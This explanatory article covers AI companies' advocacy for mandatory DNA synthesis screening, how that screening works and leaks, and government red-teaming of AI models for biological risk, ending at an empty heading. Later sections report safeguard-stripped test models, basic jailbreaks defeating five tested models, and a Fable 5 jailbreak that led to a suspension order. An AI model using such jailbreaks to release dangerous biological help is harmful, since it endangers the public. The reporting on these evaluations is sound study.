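# AI companies' advocacy for DNA synthesis screening and biodefense policy

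## How DNA synthesis screening works

Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have warned that their systems could help someone make a biological weapon. In response, they have asked governments to legally require checks on orders for synthetic DNA and to fund biodefense, which covers preventing and detecting biological attacks and outbreaks as well as the vaccines and treatments needed afterwards. They have also supported voluntary agreements for governments to test AI models.

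When a company receives an order for synthetic DNA, it checks the order for dangerous genetic sequences and checks who the buyer is. The formal name is nucleic acid synthesis screening, because the checks cover RNA as well as DNA. DNA companies began screening voluntarily in the 2000s, and in 2023 US law still did not require it.

### Synthetic DNA and the people who buy it

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as a sequence of letters. A researcher who wanted a particular gene once had to obtain an organism that carried it and copy the gene out. Now the researcher can send the sequence as a text file to a provider (a company that makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA), which builds the molecule and mails it back. Short strands can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe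 and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), which the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) wrote after workshops with providers, officials and researchers.

The customers include university, government and industrial laboratories. EBRC's policy paper *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) credits synthetic DNA with faster vaccine development and with progress in renewable manufacturing and more nutritious food. Some customers buy DNA for purposes that have little to do with living things, such as storing digital information. That example comes from HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), the US health department's current advice to the industry.

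The United States regulates who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but the genetic sequences of many pathogens are openly available, and rules about physical samples do less good when someone can build the material from a file. According to HHS, synthesis has removed the need for direct access to the natural agent or its genetic material. Synthesis providers are well placed to help prevent misuse because they see both the sequence and the buyer's details before anything physical exists, and they can decline the sale. There are relatively few large providers, so a rule aimed at them covers a lot of synthetic DNA.

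Screening addresses only one step in an attack. A segment of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself, and turning it into something dangerous takes skill. EBRC added that an attacker would have to produce the agent in quantity and deliver it effectively, and judged that a successful attack would not be straightforward.

AI developers take an interest because their models might supply some of that skill. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, which DNA companies rather than AI developers would carry out. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the letter's organizers, argues that a lack of knowledge has historically kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons, and that this barrier may erode as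 AI systems improve. A model can explain a laboratory procedure but cannot supply the DNA, so if the knowledge becomes easier to get, the points at which a person must obtain physical material matter more. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, since scientists and governments had recognized it for decades.

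### One order, from upload to shipment

The 2023 federal guidance sets out what should happen when, for example, a university laboratory orders a gene a few thousand letters long. The guidance is only advice, and practice differs between companies, but the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the vast majority of providers were already doing something similar.

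The provider first needs to know who the customer is. EBRC recommends that it collect at least a name, an affiliation, an address, a phone number and an email address, and that it verify the customer's identity for every order, dangerous or not. Large providers handle too many orders to do this by hand, so they use software that, for example, confirms the email address or checks that the shipping address belongs to the stated institution. Providers also check customers against US government lists of people and organizations under trade restrictions.

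The provider then checks the sequence, usually with a method called "best match". As *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, by the US think tank IFP, explains, software compares the order with a public database of known sequences, finds the closest one, and flags the order if that sequence belongs to a harmful pathogen. HHS recommends comparing each stretch of 200 letters, both as DNA and as protein translated in all six ways that a cell could read it. Three letters of DNA code for one unit of protein, so the matching protein stretch is 66 units long. In its guidance, HHS asked the industry to shorten the DNA stretch to 50 letters within three years, by October 2026.

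Some companies instead use a block list, comparing the order only with a list of known dangerous sequences. EBRC notes that this causes false alarms, because harmless organisms often have genes that closely resemble those of dangerous relatives. Best match avoids many of these, because a gene from the harmless relative will match the harmless relative best. Its drawback is that it considers only the top match. When the government first proposed the method in 2009, several commenters objected that some companies were already doing better. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) replied that the stricter alternatives needed clear criteria for which matches should count, which nobody had. The government preferred a weaker test that every company could apply in the same way. That seems defensible for a minimum standard, and the guidance let companies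 use any method they judged equivalent or better.

If screening finds no match, the order can go into production; otherwise, a person has to review it. HHS described a match as a trigger for further checks that does not by itself show that an order poses a risk. Developing a diagnostic test, for example, is a legitimate reason to order part of a pathogen's genome. The company's bioinformatics experts review the match, and the company then asks the customer what the DNA is for and whether their institution has approved the work. Useful evidence includes publications, grant numbers, a research plan or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. A customer without an institution can offer references, and the 2010 guidance said that a lack of affiliation should not lead to automatic refusal.

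Verifying customers is harder and less clear-cut than comparing sequences. Research laboratories commonly have one account with many users, as EBRC pointed out, so the person named on the order may not be the one who will use the DNA. Some providers sell through distributors and may never deal with the final user. The evidence that customers submit varies widely in quality, and companies have had no agreed standard for how much evidence a given sequence should require. The industry's own updated protocol addresses part of the problem by allowing DNA from regulated pathogens to go only to verified laboratories doing legitimate research, and never to distributors or resellers, SynBioBeta reported.

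If the answers satisfy the provider, it ships the order. If they do not, the guidance is that it should refuse the order and contact the FBI, which has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each field office. A provider that is unsure can ask the coordinator for advice without naming the customer. It is hard to know how often any of this happens. EBRC said only that reporting practices vary widely, and it labelled that finding anecdotal. Customers have no formal appeal. Some asked for one in 2010, but the government declined, reasoning that providers may already turn down orders for any number of reasons.

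Whatever the outcome, the provider should keep a record of the customer, the sequence, the shipment and the reasons for its decision. The 2023 guidance recommends keeping records for at least three years and suggests eight where that is not too burdensome. The 2010 guidance it replaced recommended eight years outright, to match the period within which the government can prosecute someone for possessing a biological agent without good reason.

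### Deciding what is dangerous

Screening depends on the definition of a sequence of concern. Broadly, this is a genetic sequence that contributes to an organism's ability to cause disease or to a toxin's effect. The guidance uses a narrower working definition, which covers sequences whose best match is to a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list, unless an unregulated organism has the same sequence. HHS recommended that companies adopt the broader definition "as soon as it is practical".

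The narrow definition is one that companies can apply, but EBRC observed that it can flag harmless genes and miss some hazardous sequences. Dangerous organisms have many genes that only do routine cellular work, and some hazardous sequences come from organisms that are on no list. Fixing these errors would require someone to judge the function of each sequence, and experts will disagree about where to draw the line.

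A shared list of dangerous sequences would at least make providers consistent with each other. Without one, two careful providers can reach different answers about the same order. Participants in EBRC's workshops raised several problems with the idea, including who would decide what goes on the list and who would pay to maintain it. They also disagreed about whether to keep it secret, because a well-curated list would itself be risky to publish. EBRC also reported that, at the start of 2025, providers had no way to measure how well their own systems performed.

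A company checking a single order can miss a split order, in which a buyer divides a sequence of concern among several purchases, over time or among several providers. A provider with good records can review a customer's past orders, but it cannot see what the customer bought elsewhere. The 2023 guidance encouraged companies to develop a way to detect split orders jointly while respecting privacy and trade secrets, which is difficult for competitors. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a central system that would use cryptography to spot patterns across companies without showing any of them the others' customer data. The June 2026 letter called for mandatory records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source even when no individual sequence had looked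 suspicious.

The other is the benchtop synthesizer, which lets a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering from a provider. No outside company sees what the laboratory makes unless the manufacturer has designed the machine to share that information. According to EBRC, no synthesizer on the market in April 2022 had built-in screening, and no law required it. The 2023 guidance asked manufacturers to verify buyers, build in sequence screening and user authentication, and log what each machine makes.

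### How the voluntary system grew, 2006 to 2023

Concern about DNA orders became public in 2006, when a reporter from *The Guardian* had part of a dangerous virus's DNA delivered to a London apartment. A federal advisory board on biosecurity sent the government a report on synthetic pathogens in March 2007, and agencies began working out how a screening system should work.

Five gene synthesis companies (Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009, announcing it on 19 November (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism*, 2009). In the founding release, IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the members committed to screen the complete sequence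 of every synthetic gene order against a common database of regulated pathogens, to screen every customer and to keep records for at least eight years. They also reserved the right to refuse orders and notify the authorities. One of the chief executives gave a commercial motive, saying that the industry's growth depended on "an impeccable safety record".

Eight days after that announcement, the health department published its own draft, and the final guidance followed on 13 October 2010. It told providers that they were responsible for knowing whom they were selling to and whether the product contained a sequence of concern. The guidance was voluntary, but it reminded companies of mandatory export and pathogen laws. It covered only double-stranded DNA. Building a pathogen from short single strands was harder at the time, and the government thought that screening them would significantly burden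 the companies that sold them.

The government had promised regular reviews but did not revise that text for thirteen years, while short strands became much easier to assemble and new types of products came to market. Some states grew impatient, and in 2021 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required providers and equipment makers operating in the state to screen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, questioning whether a "patchwork" of state and federal rules was the best way to handle an international problem. The same objection comes up in later debates about DNA and AI.

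The federal revision began with a request for comments in 2020 and ended on 13 October 2023. The new text, still only guidance, extended screening to RNA and single-stranded DNA, covered benchtop synthesizers, and advised resellers, research institutions and individual scientists as well as providers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2022) had welcomed this last change at the draft stage because its own expert group had found it difficult to rely on providers alone to ensure that people use synthetic DNA legitimately.

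### Where a voluntary system leaks

The IGSC's founders said in 2009 that they represented about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. By April 2022 the consortium had 23 members and still gave a figure of about 80 percent. This is the industry's own estimate of capacity, not of orders screened. EBRC repeated the number but also said that nobody knows what share of commercial synthetic DNA is screened, and thought it likely that a "nontrivial amount" comes from companies with inadequate checks or none. Membership is also a somewhat weak guarantee, because a company has to demonstrate its screening to join, but the consortium did not retest it afterwards.

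Even if the 80 percent figure is accurate, it overstates the protection against a determined buyer, who can take a refused order to a company that does not screen. The provider that refused the order loses the sale and has already paid staff to review it. EBRC made this point about flagged orders in general.

Some of the companies that do not screen are abroad, where US guidance has no force, and they can ignore it without losing access to the US market. EBRC worried that onerous domestic rules would slow American research and make American providers less competitive without reducing the international risk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (Hopkins 2026), offers a reasonable reply. It argues that the US market is valuable enough that requiring screening for sales into it could push foreign providers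 to screen too, without a treaty.

Weathers argued that screening is fairly cheap per order but takes up a growing share of what a provider spends, because the cost of making DNA is falling fast. A company that drops screening can therefore undercut those that keep it. Weathers gave no example of a provider that had stopped screening, but his argument helps explain why the industry would ask to be regulated. He reported that by July 2025 the IGSC had endorsed legislation to extend screening requirements beyond purchases made with federal money. The White House science office had introduced the requirement for those purchases in 2024 through its OSTP Framework. S. 3741, a 2026 Senate bill, would make screening mandatory for US sales in general.

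## 2023: Senate testimony and the executive order's CBRN provisions

The 2024 screening rules for federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA came out of an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Three months earlier, the head of Anthropic had warned the Senate that AI systems might soon help people carry out biological attacks. Biden's order linked that warning to DNA screening. Anthropic's own proposals that summer covered the testing and security of AI models but not DNA orders.

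### Amodei's testimony, July 2023

On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he discussed present-day problems such as bias, and the distant possibility of AI escaping human control, only fairly briefly. He wanted the senators to focus on what might happen in two to three years, when AI systems could be good enough at science for people to misuse them on a large scale, especially in biology.

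Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI systems could supply it. The study found that existing systems could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, AI would fill in all the missing pieces, giving many more people the technical ability to attempt a large attack.

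The study is hard to judge from the testimony. Amodei only outlined the findings and offered senators a private briefing. He had obvious reasons not to publish which steps a model can help with, but he also didn't give the number of experts or tasks, or a comparison with what the same people could do without a model. Without that comparison, which measures what researchers call uplift, a correct answer from a model doesn't show that the model made an attack easier. He said the government officials and private research institutes Anthropic had briefed all found the results disquieting. This is some evidence that people who knew more took the study seriously, although it comes from the company.

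Amodei's forecast also relied on AI progress being predictable. He argued that it was, because the number of chips used in training was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Combined, those rates imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. But they measure the inputs to a model, and he offered no measurement of how biological skill had risen with them. The forecast also applied only if developers did not add safeguards, so the absence of an attack would not refute it.

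Amodei was more specific about dates when Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do first. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he said he would target 2025 and 2026 for the biological risks, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

Amodei made three requests:

- **Secure the AI supply chain**, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on company servers. Developers such as Anthropic should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
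- **Require safety tests.** New models should have to pass them during development and again before release, with national security risks such as biology taking priority.
- **Pay for better measurement.** He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the work, and he supported a proposed public computing resource for AI research.

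The testing request could have been expensive for Anthropic, because a developer that failed the tests could not have released its product. Amodei acknowledged that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, adding that "this may be a necessary outcome". When questioned, he also supported recalls of models that turned out to be dangerous and a duty to report failures. The supply chain request would have imposed security costs on US developers but would also have kept chips and models away from foreign competitors. Amodei argued that a secure American lead would give the country room to regulate its own companies.

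Amodei also wanted the supply chain secured because Anthropic's safeguards covered only Anthropic's models. The company had trained its models to refuse harmful biology requests and built systems to catch users who broke its rules, but someone could still steal a model, build one or adapt a powerful model that another developer had released openly. DNA screening would address part of that problem, since it works no matter which model the buyer used. Amodei did not propose screening or ask for spending on vaccines or other biodefense, and nobody at the hearing raised DNA synthesis.

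### What the companies had already promised

Four days before the hearing, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to red-team new models, meaning that their own staff and outsiders would try to provoke dangerous behavior. They would give "significant attention" to several risks, including the ways a system might make it easier to develop, design, acquire or use biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

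They also promised to publish reports on major new models, including any tests for dangerous capabilities that they could disclose responsibly. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* has the same wording on biological risk.

These promises left the companies a lot of discretion, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable". They applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2. The companies did not say what test result would stop a release, or what qualifications the testers would need. Testers' qualifications came up at the hearing, where Blumenthal said that Anthropic had used biosecurity experts, while another company, as he recalled Amodei telling him, had given the same job to graduate students. Amodei declined to criticize other companies but agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise.

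Eight more companies joined in September. That month's version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) has a slightly weaker testing clause, under which companies would attend to biological and other risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is reasonable for a company whose product has nothing to do with biology, but it leaves the company to decide what is relevant. The White House described the promises as a bridge to government action in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and said that an executive order was on its way.

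### The order's duties for AI developers

The White House's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered subjects ranging from immigration to civil rights. Several of its provisions dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and those that placed a direct duty on AI developers concerned reporting.

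Using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The definition's first example was a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

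Each company had to tell the government what it was training or planned to train, who held the finished model, how it protected the model from theft, and how the model had done in red-teaming. NIST was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any testing they had done on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, so a company that had done no such testing had no biological results to report. The reporting provisions did not let Commerce block a release because of a bad result.

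Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so Biden used computing power as a provisional test of who had to report. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or single arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, it was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Biden also required the owners of very large computing clusters to report them, starting at a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the general threshold in about twelve days and the biological one in about seventeen minutes.

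The order gives no reason for the lower threshold. A likely reason is that a specialized model can be useful for biological design even if it is far smaller than a general chatbot, so a threshold set for chatbots would miss it. With the lower threshold, developers of specialized models would have had to report, as would the companies behind large general models. It was unclear whether the requirement covered a model trained only on genetic sequences. Such a model might not meet the definition's requirements for broad training data and tens of billions of parameters, yet the provisional threshold applied to "any model" above it. Only companies had to report models, but individuals and other organizations also had to report clusters. Commerce could change the thresholds later.

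### Studies and testing tools

The order gave most of the remaining CBRN work to government agencies. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming and to start work on ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities, including in biosecurity. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools that could assess whether a model's outputs posed biological, chemical or nuclear threats. (The government later tested companies' models under voluntary agreements.)

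The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI might help people develop or counter CBRN weapons. It had to consult AI laboratories and outside experts, then report to the president on which types of AI model posed a risk and whether the government should regulate their training, release or use. The report could have led to much heavier duties for developers.

Biden also gave the Department of Defense 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. The study would also consider whether the government's own pathogen data could become dangerous if used to train AI. The order also required a council of federal data officers to write guidelines for checking whether releasing government data could help someone make a CBRN weapon, and agencies then had to review their data.

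### Section 4.4 and DNA screening

The second half of section 4.4 turned from AI models to synthetic DNA. Its stated purpose was to reduce a risk of misuse that "could be substantially increased by AI's capabilities in this area". It divided the work among several parts of the government:

| Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Write a framework within 180 days that encouraged providers to screen, with criteria for dangerous sequences and methods for checking that screening worked |
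| NIST | Work with industry on technical specifications, the safe handling of databases of dangerous sequences, and ways to assess whether a provider complied |
| Agencies that fund life-sciences research | Make it a condition of funding that researchers buy only from providers that followed the framework |
| Department of Homeland Security | Design stress tests for screening systems and report on the results every year |

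This part of the order placed no duty on AI developers. Laboratories with federal money would have to buy from DNA providers that screened, so providers that wanted their business would have to check buyers and turn some away. Elsewhere, the order required AI developers to report to the government on their models and safeguards.

### How the 2024 Framework used federal money

OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published on 29 April 2024, made recommendations to DNA providers and set binding requirements for their federally funded customers. Federal agencies fund a great deal of biological research, so they could require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that complied. A provider could still refuse to screen, but it would lose those customers. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the same condition applied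 to purchases of benchtop synthesizers.

A provider showed compliance by signing a statement that it complied. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a post on a discussion forum, lists what the provider had to attest to, including checking customers and sequences, reporting suspicious orders, keeping records and maintaining basic information security. CDC, the federal public health agency, submitted a standard form for the statement on behalf of the White House, and funding agencies could accept a completed form as proof of compliance.

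OSTP tightened some parts of the scheme and loosened others in September 2024. Someone with authority to speak for the company now had to sign the statement, and the company had to renew it by 1 January each year and tell customers if it stopped complying. Providers were to assess the identity of every customer, including those ordering harmless DNA. OSTP let providers skip the check on a customer's legitimacy for sequences that technically counted as dangerous but posed no known risk, which should have reduced false alarms. It also gave researchers and institutions a grace period until April 2025.

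Under the 2024 rules, providers could qualify by vouching for themselves in a signed statement, a weakness that Weathers criticized in July 2025. A company with poor screening software could sign in good faith and still miss dangerous orders. The stress tests that Biden had assigned to Homeland Security could have supplied an outside check, and OSTP said it would keep exploring independent audits.

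The funding condition covered only federally funded life-sciences research, so private companies and individuals without grants, including potential attackers, could still buy DNA from providers that did not screen. Its effect would probably have been wider than the legal duty, because providers that complied had to apply their checks to their other customers too. OSTP also expected other research funders to adopt the same condition. The rules were unclear for laboratories with both public and private money, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested that these laboratories consider using only complying providers for all their purchases.

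The Framework would have become stricter on 13 October 2026. Providers were to adopt the 50-letter comparison already in the health department's guidance and look for short pieces that one customer could assemble into a dangerous sequence, including pieces bought in separate orders over time. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers were to build screening into their machines.

### What the revocation ended

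President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the grace period had ended. This withdrew the instruction to Commerce to collect reports from AI developers. The DNA requirement was harder to undo because the funding agencies had made it a condition of their grants, and such conditions can outlast the order. The Biden administration said the agencies had set the required conditions, and the Johns Hopkins center found public documents from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy confirming that those two had.

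*Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gives 26 April 2025 as the date for researchers to start checking their suppliers. Nine days later, Trump signed an order on biological research that directed OSTP to revise or replace the Framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order did not expressly cancel the existing Framework, so providers and laboratories had rules that the government had neither withdrawn nor committed to keeping. In September 2026, ASPR's page still carried a notice that a replacement was coming.

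### Which provisions the companies had asked for

Comparing the order with the earlier documents shows who had publicly proposed similar measures, but not whose advice the White House followed, since officials heard from many people. Amodei pointed out that Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March 2023.

The order's measurement provisions most closely match what Amodei requested. He had suggested NIST as the agency to oversee testing, and Biden told NIST to write the guidelines. Amodei had also said that government should take a lead in national security red-teaming, which fits the tools the order required the Department of Energy to develop. He was also worried about openly released models, and Biden told Commerce to hold a public consultation on their risks and benefits.

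On testing and cybersecurity, the order required less of AI companies than Amodei, who led one, had publicly called for. He wanted models to pass tests before release and companies to meet binding cybersecurity standards, while Biden required companies to report test results and describe the protections they had. This may be partly because Amodei was addressing Congress, which can create a licensing or approval system by law, while a president has to work with the powers that existing laws provide.

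Neither Amodei's testimony nor the July commitments contains the lower threshold for biological models or a request for the studies by Homeland Security and the National Academies. The companies had accepted that biological risk needed investigation, and the studies are consistent with that, but the documents don't show who proposed the studies.

DNA screening has a much clearer origin outside the AI industry. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an analysis from Georgetown University's CSET, says that biosecurity experts, including the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, had been recommending mandatory screening for decades. According to *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, the White House had also recommended better screening and better systems for reporting suspicious orders in its 2022 National Biodefense Strategy. OSTP could also build on the revised guidance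 that the health department released seventeen days before Biden signed the AI order.

In July 2023, two years after California's vetoed bill, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a bill to require screening nationwide. The AI order gave biosecurity specialists part of what they had long wanted, but it made screening a condition of funding rather than a general legal duty.

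Amodei's written testimony, his remarks at the hearing and the July 2023 commitments contain no statement on DNA screening. AI companies may have addressed the subject elsewhere before the end of 2024, in consultation responses, blog posts or private meetings. But these were prominent occasions for stating a position on biological risk, and each time the proposed response was to test and secure the models. Amodei's point about scarce knowledge could also have led him to support screening, and the June 2026 letter used it to argue for screening.

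## Government testing of AI models for biological risk, 2023 to 2026

Amodei had asked the Senate to require AI models to pass safety tests before release, but the government testing that followed is voluntary. AI companies let government scientists examine their models, often before release, and then decide for themselves what to do about the results. The main testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

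### How a test works

An AI company and a government body first agree on access. When a major new model is nearly ready, the company lets the government's testers use it. The testers give the model questions and tasks, tell the company what they found and may suggest changes. The company can then strengthen its safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead as planned.

Companies train their public models to refuse many questions about dangerous pathogens. A tester who got only refusals would learn that the safeguards worked on those questions, but not what information the model could give without them. That matters because users can sometimes get around the safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and someone who stole the model could try to remove them. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements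 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Testers can check the safeguards separately by trying to jailbreak the version the company intends to release. A company needs to know both how much a model knows about pathogens and how hard its safeguards are to defeat, because a very knowledgeable model may still be reasonable to release if its safeguards are very hard to defeat.

Testing before release is also awkward to schedule, because the company may change the model after an early test, and a late test leaves little time to fix problems. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico in April 2024 that such testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Haven (2024) quoted him in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* while asking whether the government could make such testing work.

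### The first agreements, 2023 and 2024

The UK began testing first. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers pledged to give its AI Safety Institute access to their models. By June 2024, Haven reported, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so. OpenAI had shared models already on the market, but it was unclear whether it had given the institute access to any before launch, which was the most useful part of the pledge.

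OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute on 29 August 2024. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to give them feedback together with its UK counterpart. NIST did not define "major new model" in the announcement or specify how long before release the institute would receive one.

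Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. Haven asked what would happen if testers found a serious problem, and contrasted the agreements with aviation and other transport, where enforceable standards had improved safety. She also doubted that the institute could hire the people it needed, since leading AI researchers could earn close to $1 million a year in the private sector. Hiring is probably harder still for biological testing, because testers have to understand both AI models and dangerous pathogens.

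### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute after Executive Order 14110, so President Trump's revocation of that order put the institute's future in doubt. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Both administrations wanted the government to test models for biological misuse, though they disagreed about much else in AI policy.

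CAISI remained part of NIST and became the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

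The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified testing is useful for biology because officials who know classified details of weapons programs can ask the model about them directly, which they couldn't do in a test that a company runs in its own offices.

The announcement contains no results and does not show how many of the 40 evaluations dealt with biology. It also does not mention a duty to publish or a power to delay a release. NIST instead referred to "driving voluntary product improvements". A company that signs gives up some staff time and lets outsiders see its model early, but keeps the final decision on release. It can also gain politically. In 2025, for example, OpenAI proposed pairing voluntary federal testing with relief from state AI laws.

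### What the published biology tests found

The UK institute has published more about biology. In May 2024 it released results for five unnamed models, which it had tested on more than 600 private, expert-written questions in chemistry and biology. Several answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. The institute also found that basic jailbreaks worked on all five, so their safeguards would not have kept that knowledge from a persistent user.

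This test measured only knowledge, not uplift, which would have required a comparison with people who had no access to a model. A biology graduate would also do well on many of the questions, and most of the underlying facts are probably in textbooks.

The UK institute reported a comparison of this kind in December 2025. People without expertise tried to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus from scratch. Those who could use AI models were almost five times as likely to succeed as those who had only the internet. This is much better evidence of uplift than a quiz score, although the ratio alone does not show how often either group succeeded. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, and anyone with a protocol would still need the virus's genetic material.

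In late 2024 the US and UK institutes also published joint evaluations of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Both evaluations covered biology, cybersecurity and software development. The institutes tested the models before release but published the results afterwards, and they described their findings as preliminary. The companies therefore had the results in time to act on them, but outsiders saw them only after the companies had released the models.

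### Work with the national laboratories

Some testing partnerships involve the Department of Energy's national laboratories. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of how well AI could help people with practical laboratory work. They planned to have experts and novices carry out harmless standard procedures, such as inserting foreign DNA into a host organism, with help from a model that could process images and speech. A written exam can't test whether a model can look at a failed experiment and explain what went wrong, which is the kind of practical help a novice would be most likely to lack.

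The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a program that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. In early tests it sorted about 96 percent of conversations correctly. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, so Anthropic could use the government's knowledge without receiving its secrets. The same approach could work for biology, but it would probably be harder, because ordinary medical research has much more in common with work on biological weapons than ordinary physics has with bomb design.

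### Whether the government can stop a release

CAISI's announcements describe no power to block a model, but its parent agency, the Commerce Department, has other powers. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that Commerce sent the letter ordering the suspension, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

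Anthropic reported no biological reason for the order. The letter did not specify the security concern, which the company understood to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed used the technique to find minor software flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

The case is still relevant to biological testing because the US government and the UK institute, along with private organizations and Anthropic's own staff, had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic accepted that someone probably would eventually. Cooperating with voluntary tests did not protect the company from a government order under export control law, which has no agreed standard for when an AI model is too dangerous to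 sell.

Anthropic objected to this order but wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent process set out in statute. This position is close to what Amodei told the Senate in 2023. It goes well beyond the voluntary agreements, under which a company could release a model even after learning that it gives serious help with a biological weapon.

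### The case for the testing, and its limits

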